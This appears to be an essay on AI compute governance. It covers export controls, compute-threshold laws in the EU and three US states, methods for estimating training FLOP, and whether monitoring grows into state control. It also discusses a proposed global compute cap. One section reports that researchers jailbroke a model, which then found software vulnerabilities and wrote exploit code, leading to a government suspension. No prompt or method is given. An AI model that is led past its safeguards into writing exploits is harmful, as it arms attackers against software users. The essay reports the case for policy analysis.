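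Control over the frontier may erode more slowly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the efficiency gained between 2012 and 2023 came from innovations that help more as compute grows, and that small models improved more slowly than earlier estimates implied. If that pattern continues, the developers with the most compute will also gain the most from better algorithms.

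Developers behind the frontier can also narrow the gap through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. This is partly why ChinaTalk expects Chinese models to trail American ones by less than the difference in compute suggests. But a distilled model still needs chips to serve its users, and 760 H100s wouldn't serve very many.

Training across several sites is a problem mainly for rules that apply to one building at a time. BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which share work over a network, although Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear whether the capacity of separate customers must be combined. When one company owns all the sites, its purchases and power use remain visible. Training over the ordinary internet, on machines with many owners, would be much harder to monitor. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the largest such runs used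 about a thousandth of the compute of frontier runs, but were growing about twentyfold a year, compared with about fivefold at the frontier. The gap would close in five years if both rates held, but they probably won't, because volunteers would together need to contribute as many chips as a leading company owns.

Chinese chip production is the more serious threat, since a second supply chain would remove the chokepoint, but it is still small. A senior US export control official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, although private estimates were higher. ChinaTalk estimates, using numbers it calls illustrative, that Chinese companies rent the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s in large clusters abroad, roughly a third of all the compute they could use to train the most advanced models. At the rate the official gave, Huawei would need at least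 six years to produce that much compute.

Chinese demand for American chips remains strong. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million of Nvidia's H200s for data centers in Southeast Asia, and BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Blocking such purchases adds to the demand for a Chinese alternative, and SMIC will presumably get better at making one. Control over the chip supply is therefore likely to stop working on Chinese developers first, possibly within several years. It should last longer for American developers, who have no comparable reason to leave Nvidia, Google and TSMC.

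## Compute thresholds in law and whether they keep new firms out

Export controls affect who gets American chips abroad, but they put no duties on a company that trains a model at home. Four other laws do, once training compute exceeds a set amount, called a compute threshold. Critics argue that these duties protect the companies already at the frontier because newcomers can less easily afford them. How true this is depends on where the thresholds are and what it costs to reach them.

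### The four laws

| Law | Training compute | Annual revenue test | Duties start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | None | August 2, 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $500 million for the full duties | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $500 million for the full duties | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $500 million for the full duties | January 1, 2027, with the safety framework and audits a year later |

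The EU's AI Act has the lowest threshold. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), and assess and reduce systemic risks, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. Lighter duties, such as documentation and a copyright policy, begin at 10^23 FLOP for models that generate language.

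The three American laws share most of their wording. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) has two tiers. Any developer above 10^26 FLOP must publish a short report with each new model, listing details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report such risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

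A developer that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting its affiliates, must do much more. It must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must also summarize its risk assessments for each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

New York's governor signed the current version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The act closely follows California's law but allows only 72 hours to report an incident (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Large developers must also file a disclosure statement every two years and share the cost of the office that administers the law. They may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without a current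 statement. This requirement is closer to registration than to licensing, because the act gives the office no grounds for refusing a complete and truthful filing.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds an annual audit by an independent third party. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and writes a report, which the developer must publish with appropriate redactions.

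None of the four laws caps training compute, so a developer that meets their requirements can train as large a model as it can pay for.

### Estimating the FLOP in a training run

A developer can estimate the size of a run from the model's design. For each token (a word or part of a word) that passes through the network, every weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more per weight. The total is therefore roughly

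training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion weights, so the formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That total is nearly four times the European threshold and well under half the American one.

An annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines also covers a hardware-based method, which multiplies the number of chips by the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. Meta reported about 30.8 million H100-hours for the same model and a utilization of roughly 40%. With a peak speed of 990 trillion operations per second per chip, this gives about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The two estimates differ by about 15%, which doesn't matter for Llama but would matter a great deal for a model near the threshold.

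For models that use only some of their weights for each token, the formula should count only the weights used. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion per token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives an estimate of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. Counting all 671 billion weights would wrongly give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold.

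### The price of reaching the threshold

If a developer rents H100s with a peak speed of 990 trillion operations per second and achieves 30% of that speed, each chip completes about 1.07 × 10^18 operations an hour. A 10^26 FLOP run then takes about 93.5 million chip-hours. Rental prices vary with contract length and market conditions, so a range is more useful than a single price.

| Training compute | H100-hours | At $2 an hour | At $3 an hour | At $4 an hour |
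|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 93,500 | $187,000 | $281,000 | $374,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 9.35 million | $18.7 million | $28.1 million | $37.4 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 93.5 million | $187 million | $281 million | $374 million |

A very efficient developer could pay less. Training in 8-bit arithmetic doubles the chip's peak speed, and with 40% utilization the 10^26 run would cost about $70 million at $2 per chip-hour. Newer chips should lower the cost further. But the table leaves out salaries, data, failed runs and the experiments before the final run.

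### Fixed costs and small firms

The argument that these laws keep new firms out has three premises. The first is that much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it takes up a larger share of a small firm's budget. The second is that compute keeps getting cheaper, so a threshold that stays the same covers more firms every year. The third is that the laws' duties also apply to people who adapt models or release them openly, who often have the least money.

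The claim about fixed costs is correct but incomplete. A safety framework takes about as much work to write for a company with one model as for a company with ten. Reliable figures for the cost of complying with these laws are hard to find, so the figures here are hypothetical. Suppose a developer needs 20 full-time staff at $300,000 each and a $1 million audit, for a total of $7 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.035% of it on compliance, while one with $500 million would spend 1.4%, a share 40 times as large.

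But 1.4% of revenue probably wouldn't stop a company that can afford frontier training, because the same $7 million is less than 4% of the price of one 10^26 FLOP run at $2 an hour. Firms with less revenue don't have to produce the framework or undergo the audit, and their short report mostly contains facts they would publish anyway when launching a product. California's and New York's civil penalties for breaking the reporting rules also apply only to large developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York.

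California's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The law's revenue test serves that aim, though the statement is not evidence of the law's effect. The original version of New York's RAISE Act would have been harder on newcomers. It defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models, according to JD Supra, so a start-up with no revenue could have qualified after a single large training run. The amendment replaced this spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

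Under the revenue test, a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product to sell has only the light duties, however capable its models are. This helps new firms enter the market, but it is bad for safety if well-funded, secretive laboratories are among the developers that should be monitored.

The objection is stronger in Europe, where there is no revenue test and the threshold is ten times lower. Seven million dollars is about 37% of the price of a 10^25 FLOP run at $2 an hour. A developer might well need fewer people to comply with the European duties for one modest model, but even $3.5 million would add noticeably to the budget. A European start-up that wants to train a model like Llama 3.1 from scratch has a better case for objecting than an American one that wants to train something larger.

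Complying with several laws can also cost more than complying with one, but the American states have limited this problem by copying each other. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard, which suggests that one framework could meet most of the requirements of all three. New York will also charge large developers "pro rata shares" of its office's costs, but the act doesn't define the proportion. If the office divides its costs equally, the smallest of these developers will pay as much as Google.

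### Cheaper compute and a fixed line

Thresholds set at a fixed number of operations cover more models over time. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first known model above 10^25 FLOP. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30, from about a dozen developers. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (90% intervals). The number of firms would be smaller, because the leading developers release several models each.

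Falling prices have the same effect. If the amount of computing a dollar buys continues to double every two to two and a half years, the $187 million run will cost between $33 million and $47 million in five years. It will be much further from the frontier, and a developer doing a run that size will look more like the smaller companies the California legislature meant to spare.

All four laws provide, to some degree, for changing their thresholds. The AI Act requires the European Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which the Commission can do without a new law. The Commission says the threshold is "currently under review", but it was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 2026. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from January 1, 2027, which take effect only if the legislature acts.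 New York's office will make its first recommendations in 2028, and the Illinois agency must do so by January 2029.

This premise is correct about the compute thresholds and likely to stay correct for a while, since legislatures are slow. In the United States, the revenue test limits the burden on small firms. A small firm that exceeds 10^26 FLOP in 2029 will have to publish a short report and disclose serious incidents, but it won't need an auditor until its revenue also reaches $500 million. Sastry and colleagues recommended in 2024 that compute governance exclude small-scale computing and that governments periodically revisit which technologies they control. The American laws follow the first recommendation better than the second.

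### People who adapt or openly release models

Many companies take an existing large model, train it further on their own data and sell the result. If this made them responsible for the whole model, compute-threshold laws would affect thousands of firms with no plans to build frontier models.

The EU's compute thresholds usually don't keep out new firms that build on existing models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that people who modify a model don't automatically take on all the duties of its developer. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives the cutoff as one third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, this is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or some $24 million of chip time at $2 an hour. Ordinary customization uses a tiny fraction of that. Someone who exceeds the cutoff with a systemic-risk model must comply with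 all the systemic-risk duties, even though another company did most of the training.

California and New York count later fine-tuning toward a model's total compute, but both define a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use". On a natural reading, a start-up that downloads a 10^26 FLOP model and fine-tunes it slightly would not be a frontier developer, because it has used little compute itself. Illinois omits the quoted words, so its definition could be read more broadly, though a court would probably hesitate to treat a few hours of fine-tuning as training a frontier model.

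The original New York law also covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million. At the prices above, $5 million buys about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is far below the main threshold. The current version has no such clause.

Releasing the largest models openly does not exempt their developers. California's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy and modify, which covers publishing the weights. The AI Act spares openly released models some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk. These rules mainly affect rich companies that release very large models, such as Meta with Llama, but they could also hurt newcomers indirectly. If those companies stopped publishing their weights because of the duties, start-ups that build on free models would lose their starting point, even though the start-ups themselves are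 exempt from the law.

New York exempts academic research at its accredited colleges and the Empire AI consortium, a shared computing project for the state's research institutions. California has no comparable exemption, but few universities are likely to need one at $187 million per training run.

### Evidence on entry

No study seems to have measured whether any of these laws has kept a firm out. None could have done so yet for the New York and Illinois laws, because their duties haven't begun, and California's law is less than a year old.

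The number of developers that had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP rose from one in 2023 to about a dozen in mid-2025. That rise doesn't show whether the law keeps new firms out, because it happened before the European duties began. A fall in new entrants after 2025 wouldn't show that the law was responsible either, because the cost of staying at the frontier has been rising much faster than any plausible cost of compliance, and that alone could keep new firms away.

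Researchers might eventually be able to tell from data on training compute whether the duties are a serious burden. If they are, some developers would presumably stop just short of the thresholds, and there would be a suspicious number of models at 9 × 10^24 or 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Companies are less likely to hold their revenue at $499 million, since few would turn down sales to avoid hiring an auditor. Even the test on models would be weak, because there are so few of them and many developers keep their training compute secret.

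For now, the comparison of costs is the best argument against a large effect in the United States. It can't rule out subtler effects, such as investors avoiding a company because they expect stricter rules later. Even if leading firms lobbied for rules that suit them, that wouldn't show that the present thresholds exclude anyone.

### Whether FLOP tracks risk

The case for imposing even a small burden is weaker if training compute is a poor guide to danger. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), argue that compute is the best initial filter because it correlates with what a model can do, developers can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can check it. They think it should identify the models that deserve a closer look, but shouldn't alone determine which safety measures a developer must take. Tests of the models should also inform that decision.

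Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, was much more skeptical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, and pointed to small recent models that outperform much larger older ones. She concluded that a threshold fixed in law would probably fail to reduce risk. If governments use thresholds anyway, she recommended that they update them as the field changes and combine compute with other measures.

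Hooker seems right about any fixed threshold, and DeepSeek's V3, which came out after her paper, is a good example. But her objection is weaker against a reporting rule than against a rule that treats every model below the threshold as safe. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that it might then need another law. The AI Act addresses the objection more directly by letting regulators designate models below 10^25.

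The growth of reinforcement learning is one of two changes in how developers build models that have since made the dispute harder. The American laws explicitly count it, but the standard formula doesn't capture it well. Producing an attempt at a task takes about two operations per weight for every token, and a developer may discard most attempts. If a model generates ten tokens for each one it learns from, each learned token takes 10 × 2 + 6 = 26 operations per weight instead of 6. Applying the formula to the learned tokens alone would give an estimate more than four times too low.

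Reinforcement learning has also made training compute a less reliable guide to a model's ability. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a less capable model released earlier that year. OpenAI had put more of its effort on GPT-5 into the later stages of training.

The other change is that models now often work through a problem at length before they answer. A model with 100 billion weights uses about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens and a hundred times as much to write 100,000. The longer attempt may solve a problem that the shorter one can't, but it adds nothing to the training compute that the laws count. Two copies of the same model can therefore differ substantially in capability, depending on how much compute their users devote to inference.

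This makes the compute threshold a weaker measure of danger, but there is no obvious replacement. A capability test would track risk more closely, but a developer can run it only once there is a model to test. A revenue threshold is easy to check and protects small firms, but revenue has no particular connection to what a model can do.

A relative threshold would solve part of the problem for newcomers. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would cover only 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. That number would stay steady as compute got cheaper, and a firm training a model the size of an older frontier model would no longer be covered. But regiulators would need to know the size of the largest run, which leading developers often don't disclose. California's law requires its Department of Technology to prefer definitions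 that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply before they start training. A threshold based on a competitor's undisclosed training run would be hard to verify and hard to apply in advance.

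## Whether monitoring powers turn into central control

Some critics accept that a reporting rule leaves every developer free to train, but object to it because they expect it to expand. They argue that monitoring gives one office information and some legal authority, and that officials in a crisis use whatever authority they have and seldom give it back. They also argue that an agency whose power depends on a few suppliers comes to want their number to stay small. If all of this is true, monitoring is an early stage of central control.

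The claim that monitoring powers turn into central control is about likelihood. People sometimes make the stronger claim that monitoring already is centralization, which is wrong if a company that files a report may go ahead whatever the official thinks of it. The claim about likelihood could still be right, but judging it requires comparing the risk with and without monitoring. For example, if a government with a compute register has a 25% chance of taking control of frontier training within ten years, and a government without one has a 20% chance, the register adds five percentage points, not 25. These numbers are invented, but the chance without a register can't be zero, because in June 2026 the US government forced a leading model offline without one.

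### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on June 9, 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners working on cyber defense. Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

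The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

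Legally, this was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell one company privately that it now needs an export license. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that the department cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technology, and 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China and Russia. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in such countries would obtain the models, according to Freifeld, who saw the letter for Reuters. But the restriction applied to foreigners from every country.

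The legal case is weakest on whether remote use of a model counts as an "export". US rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's country. But a Fable user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, which fits its older advice on cloud computing. The department's best reply is probably that foreign users could distill the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework plausible for weights and arguably for dangerous outputs, but far less clear for remote use alone. In January the House had passed a bill to cover remote access, but it had not become law.

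More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts soon asked the government to lift the restrictions. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions about his authority and evidence in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo. A legal technology company sued on June 23. On June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, he announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The controls had lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to the public on the 19th day.

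### Whether compute monitoring played a part

Compute monitoring apparently played no part in this case. The trigger was a report about prompting, and neither Anthropic's timeline nor the department's later testimony to Congress mentions training compute, chip records or cloud usage. The federal duty to report large training runs had ended in January 2025.

A compute supplier did play a part. Rozenshtein points out that Amazon is both a major investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud providers. But Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak by using the model, as any skilled customer could have, not by inspecting what Anthropic ran on Amazon's chips. The government also had information from testing. Anthropic had worked with federal officials on Fable's safeguards before the launch, and a person close to the company told Freifeld that the government had approved the release. If that's true,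 officials changed their minds because of new evidence about the model's behavior, which they couldn't have gotten by counting chips.

So the June order mostly raises the chance of control without monitoring in the comparison above. It is not an example of compute monitoring growing into control.

More monitoring of customers might have made the order less damaging, because Americans could have kept their access if Anthropic had known its users' nationalities. I would not count this entirely in monitoring's favor, since an order that does not hurt American voters is also easier to issue. In *AI #173*, the blogger Zvi noted that Anthropic had added identity checks to its privacy terms, which he took as preparation for complying with the new export controls. If he is right, control led to monitoring here, whereas critics predict that monitoring will lead to control.

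### Whether information brings authority with it

The critics' first premise combines two claims, and one of them, that monitoring creates a store of information, is certainly true. Sastry and colleagues warn of "concentrated repositories of information" that would attract bad actors, and of leaks that could help a company's competitors or a rival country. A full chip register would be useful to a foreign intelligence service.

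Whether the office also gains authority depends on the statute. A law can require reports and fine companies that don't file them without giving anyone the power to stop a training run. The 2023 executive order was less reassuring because it based its reporting duty on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which also lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones for national defense. President Biden's order used the act to collect information, but a later president could have tried to use the act's other powers.

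Nuclear safeguards are a case where monitoring expanded without turning into central control. Under the standard agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, a country without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material and inspectors check the accounts. After inspectors discovered in 1991 that Iraq had run a secret weapons program, the agency developed a protocol that gives them more information and wider access. But the agency still can't license or close reactors, and it has to refer violations to the UN Security Council. Its 1956 statute provides for countries to deposit surplus plutonium with it in some circumstances, but it has never used this power, probably because its member governments don't want it to have such control. A national compute regulator wouldn't face that resistance, so this case is better evidence about an international chip register than about a domestic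 one.

Financial monitoring, by contrast, did expand into control. The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks keep records and report large cash transactions, and in the 1990s they also had to report suspicious ones. Section 311 of the Patriot Act of 2001 then gave the Treasury five "special measures" against foreign banks it considers a serious money-laundering concern. Four let the Treasury require records or information. The fifth lets it forbid American banks to hold accounts for the foreign bank, which can cut that bank off from the dollar.

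This is very close to what the critics expect, although it took 31 years, a terrorist attack and a new act of Congress. The reporting duty also widened without any new law, because the threshold for cash reports stayed at $10,000 for half a century while prices rose about sevenfold. Banks therefore had to report transactions that were much smaller in real terms. A reporting duty based on a fixed compute threshold similarly widens over time.

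### What officials reach for in a crisis

The events of June are good evidence for the second premise. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, wrote that the administration chose export controls as "the sharpest sword available to it on short notice". IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* similarly suggests that the order covered foreign nationals because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. The administration was already preparing another approach. Ten days before the order, President Trump had told agencies to design a voluntary review of new models before release, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

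BIS also expanded its use of "is informed" letters without new legislation. It had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China, and in June it applied one to the use of a model. This is probably the closest precedent in AI for what the critics fear. But the letters were a licensing power from the start, so this is an example of licensing expanding rather than reporting turning into licensing.

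Officials also used this authority selectively, so "whatever authority they have" is too strong. Anthropic reported that GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, either the danger was minor or the department left equal dangers alone. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI received only a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

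David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration acted after Anthropic refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Others suspected retaliation. Earlier in the year, the government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The public evidence doesn't establish the motive, and it is hard to see what could, because the department had published no criteria for checking its decision.

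The June authority was so useful because officials could apply it to a single company, secretly and immediately. A duty to report training runs gives them no comparable power. The second premise is therefore a good reason to worry about statutes that grant broad discretion, including monitoring laws that do so, but a weak reason to worry about reporting requirements alone.

### Orders that end and powers that stay

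Three cases count against the third premise if the test is whether governments withdraw their AI controls. The June order ended after 18 days. The 2023 reporting order lasted less than fifteen months. BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, four months after issuing it. But three cases are too few to establish a rate, and in two of them a new administration was reversing its predecessor's policy.

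The government can also end an order and keep the power to issue another. When Lutnick partly lifted the controls on June 26, he reserved the right to change the license requirements and the list of approved organizations "at any time". That power limits companies' freedom to skip the voluntary review. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that companies now know the agency has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they skip it, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

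Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important models, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. On the day the controls ended, it was still coordinating with officials on which other partners could have Mythos 5. The critics are therefore largely right about the influence the formal order left behind, though wrong about the order itself. Kessler presented the restrictions more favorably, as a step toward objective standards for the whole government (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*).

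### The regulator's interest in chokepoints

The fourth premise has a plausible mechanism but little direct evidence. A chip register is easier to run when there are few manufacturers, so officials whose careers depend on the register might well come to see a new manufacturer as a problem.

American policy toward chipmakers gives mixed evidence. Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China, partly to stop it from building its own advanced supply chain, which helps preserve the chokepoint. But under the CHIPS Act of the same year, the United States has also committed tens of billions of dollars to new domestic factories, including some for Intel and Samsung, TSMC's nearest rivals. It seems to care more about having suppliers within its reach than about keeping them few. Military and economic competition explain both policies well enough, so neither shows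 a regulator protecting suppliers to make monitoring easier.

The evidence from BIS is also mixed. The agency asked Congress to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, which fits the idea that regulators like to grow. But it had added nobody to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

The June case suggests a version of this premise that worries me more than the one about chip factories. A single letter took Fable 5 offline because Anthropic keeps the weights and serves the model itself. Had Anthropic published the weights, thousands of people might have had copies by June 12, and no letter to the company could have recalled them. An official who wants to be able to switch models off therefore has a reason to prefer a few companies with closed models to many developers with open ones. Nobody has shown that anyone at the Commerce Department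 thought this way. But such a preference would affect who may develop and release AI more directly than a preference for one chip manufacturer over two.

### What five guardrails would have changed

Sastry and colleagues anticipated much of this argument in 2024 and proposed five guardrails. Those guardrails were for controls on compute, so they need some adapting to fit an order about access to a model.

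| Guardrail | Probable effect on the June order |
|---|---|
| Exclude small-scale and non-AI computing | None, since the order concerned a frontier model |
| Protect privacy | Narrower, if Anthropic could have confirmed users' eligibility without collecting their identity documents |
| Use advance controls only for grave harms | Possibly no order, depending on who judged the harm |
| Review controls at least once a year | None on an order that lasted 18 days, though an earlier review might have narrowed the regulation behind it |
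| Require substantive and procedural safeguards | The largest, through limits on the order's scope, advance notice or a court's review |

The first guardrail works much better for hardware than for models. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data center AI chips were about one in 400,000 of the chips made in 2022, so a rule for those chips can leave nearly everyone else unaffected. But an order against a popular model affects all of its users, however little computing each does.

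The third depends on who applies it. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled a cyberweapon to operate, which would be a grave harm on almost any definition, while Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor. Kessler said that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for assessing the risk. Researchers there later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong, according to Anthropic's summary of their view, which is not their own report. Lutnick might not have been able to send the letter if he had first needed their written finding that the old safeguards were inadequate.

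The fifth would have changed the most. Sastry and colleagues list public notice and comment on new rules, judicial review, internal inspectors general, whistleblower protection and public reports. "Is informed" letters exist partly to avoid the delay of notice and comment. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed this letter and said that the law didn't require them to. The four House members asked whether Commerce had skipped the notice and interagency process that the statute prescribes for emerging technology. Congress is also partly responsible, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most actions under it from the general laws on rulemaking and judicial review.

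These safeguards take time, and months of public comment would have been far too slow if the jailbreak had exposed a working cyberweapon. Anthropic's own policy proposal, published shortly before the order, would have courts enforce such restrictions except when a risk is imminent. Zvi objected that the government had just treated Fable 5 as an imminent risk on 90 minutes' notice. An emergency exception therefore needs a time limit. The order could have taken effect immediately but expired after ten days unless a court or an independent evaluator upheld it. The government could then still have acted on June 12, and Fable 5 could have been back by June 22 if the evidence was as thin as Anthropic claimed.

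Many critics of the June order want a better-defined power rather than none. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party testing two days before the letter. He also wanted the government to have the power to block models that such testing found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favoritism. *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026) calls on Congress to clarify who may order a shutdown. A law of this kind would openly give officials discretion over which models people may use.

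A law that only requires compute reports could include stricter limits, since it needs no emergency exception. Congress could forbid the agency from using the reports as grounds for blocking a training run, base the reporting requirement on a new statute instead of the Defense Production Act, and make the law expire after a few years. A later Congress could repeal those limits, and the history of bank reporting suggests it might, but it would have to hold a public vote.

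## Global compute caps and restricted data centers

A compute cap, unlike a reporting law, limits the training compute anyone may use, and a global cap would apply that limit in every country. Enforcing a cap requires all the monitoring described so far, plus the power to forbid a training run.

Andrea Miotti, founder of the British campaign group ControlAI, and Akash Wasil proposed an early compute cap in *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Countries that signed the treaty would ban the development of AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. They would also promise to avoid an AI arms race, protect whistleblowers, test emergency plans and negotiate to create an agency to enforce the ban. In a separate paper that year, Miotti and two other co-authors paired such a ban with a single international laboratory that could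 work above the limit.

### What the MIRI agreement would forbid

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, published a much more detailed agreement in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to prevent AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until researchers know how to build it safely. They think this could take decades, and that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the wait. Together with MIRI's *Summary*, their report gives these limits:

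| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring |
| Post-training (the stages after pre-training) with more than 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| A cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a monitored facility |

The prohibition starts at a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American ones. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so DeepSeek could not legally repeat the run under the prohibition. A run at the limit would cost about $1.9 million at the prices and efficiency assumed earlier for rented H100s.

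The cluster limit is about the size of a well-funded university laboratory's cluster. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025 and, at the same efficiency, would need about 24 days to perform 10^22 operations and nearly seven years to perform 10^24. The owner of an unmonitored cluster could therefore break the approval rule within a month, but would struggle to break the prohibition without secretly linking up with other owners.

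Anyone with a larger cluster would have to move it to a monitored site, and countries would have to keep these sites few enough to inspect. Before a run of more than 10^22 FLOP, the developer would send its code, data and compute estimate to a new agency, the Coalition Technical Body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run, apparently even if the laboratory was in a third country. The agency could then pause the run at any time.

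The United States and China would also be the first, and perhaps only, members of an Executive Council that runs the agreement by unanimous consensus. Scher and colleagues chose them because most frontier development happens there and a small council can change the rules quickly. In an emergency, the agency's director-general could act alone to change the thresholds, but only for 30 days.

The agreement also restricts research, since better algorithms would let developers train more capable models without exceeding the FLOP limits. The restricted topics include training methods that would greatly raise general capability or reduce the compute needed to reach it, training spread over many sites, and more efficient AI chips. Members would have to ban both conducting and sharing the most sensitive research. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars would remain legal.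 Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research, few enough that governments could monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

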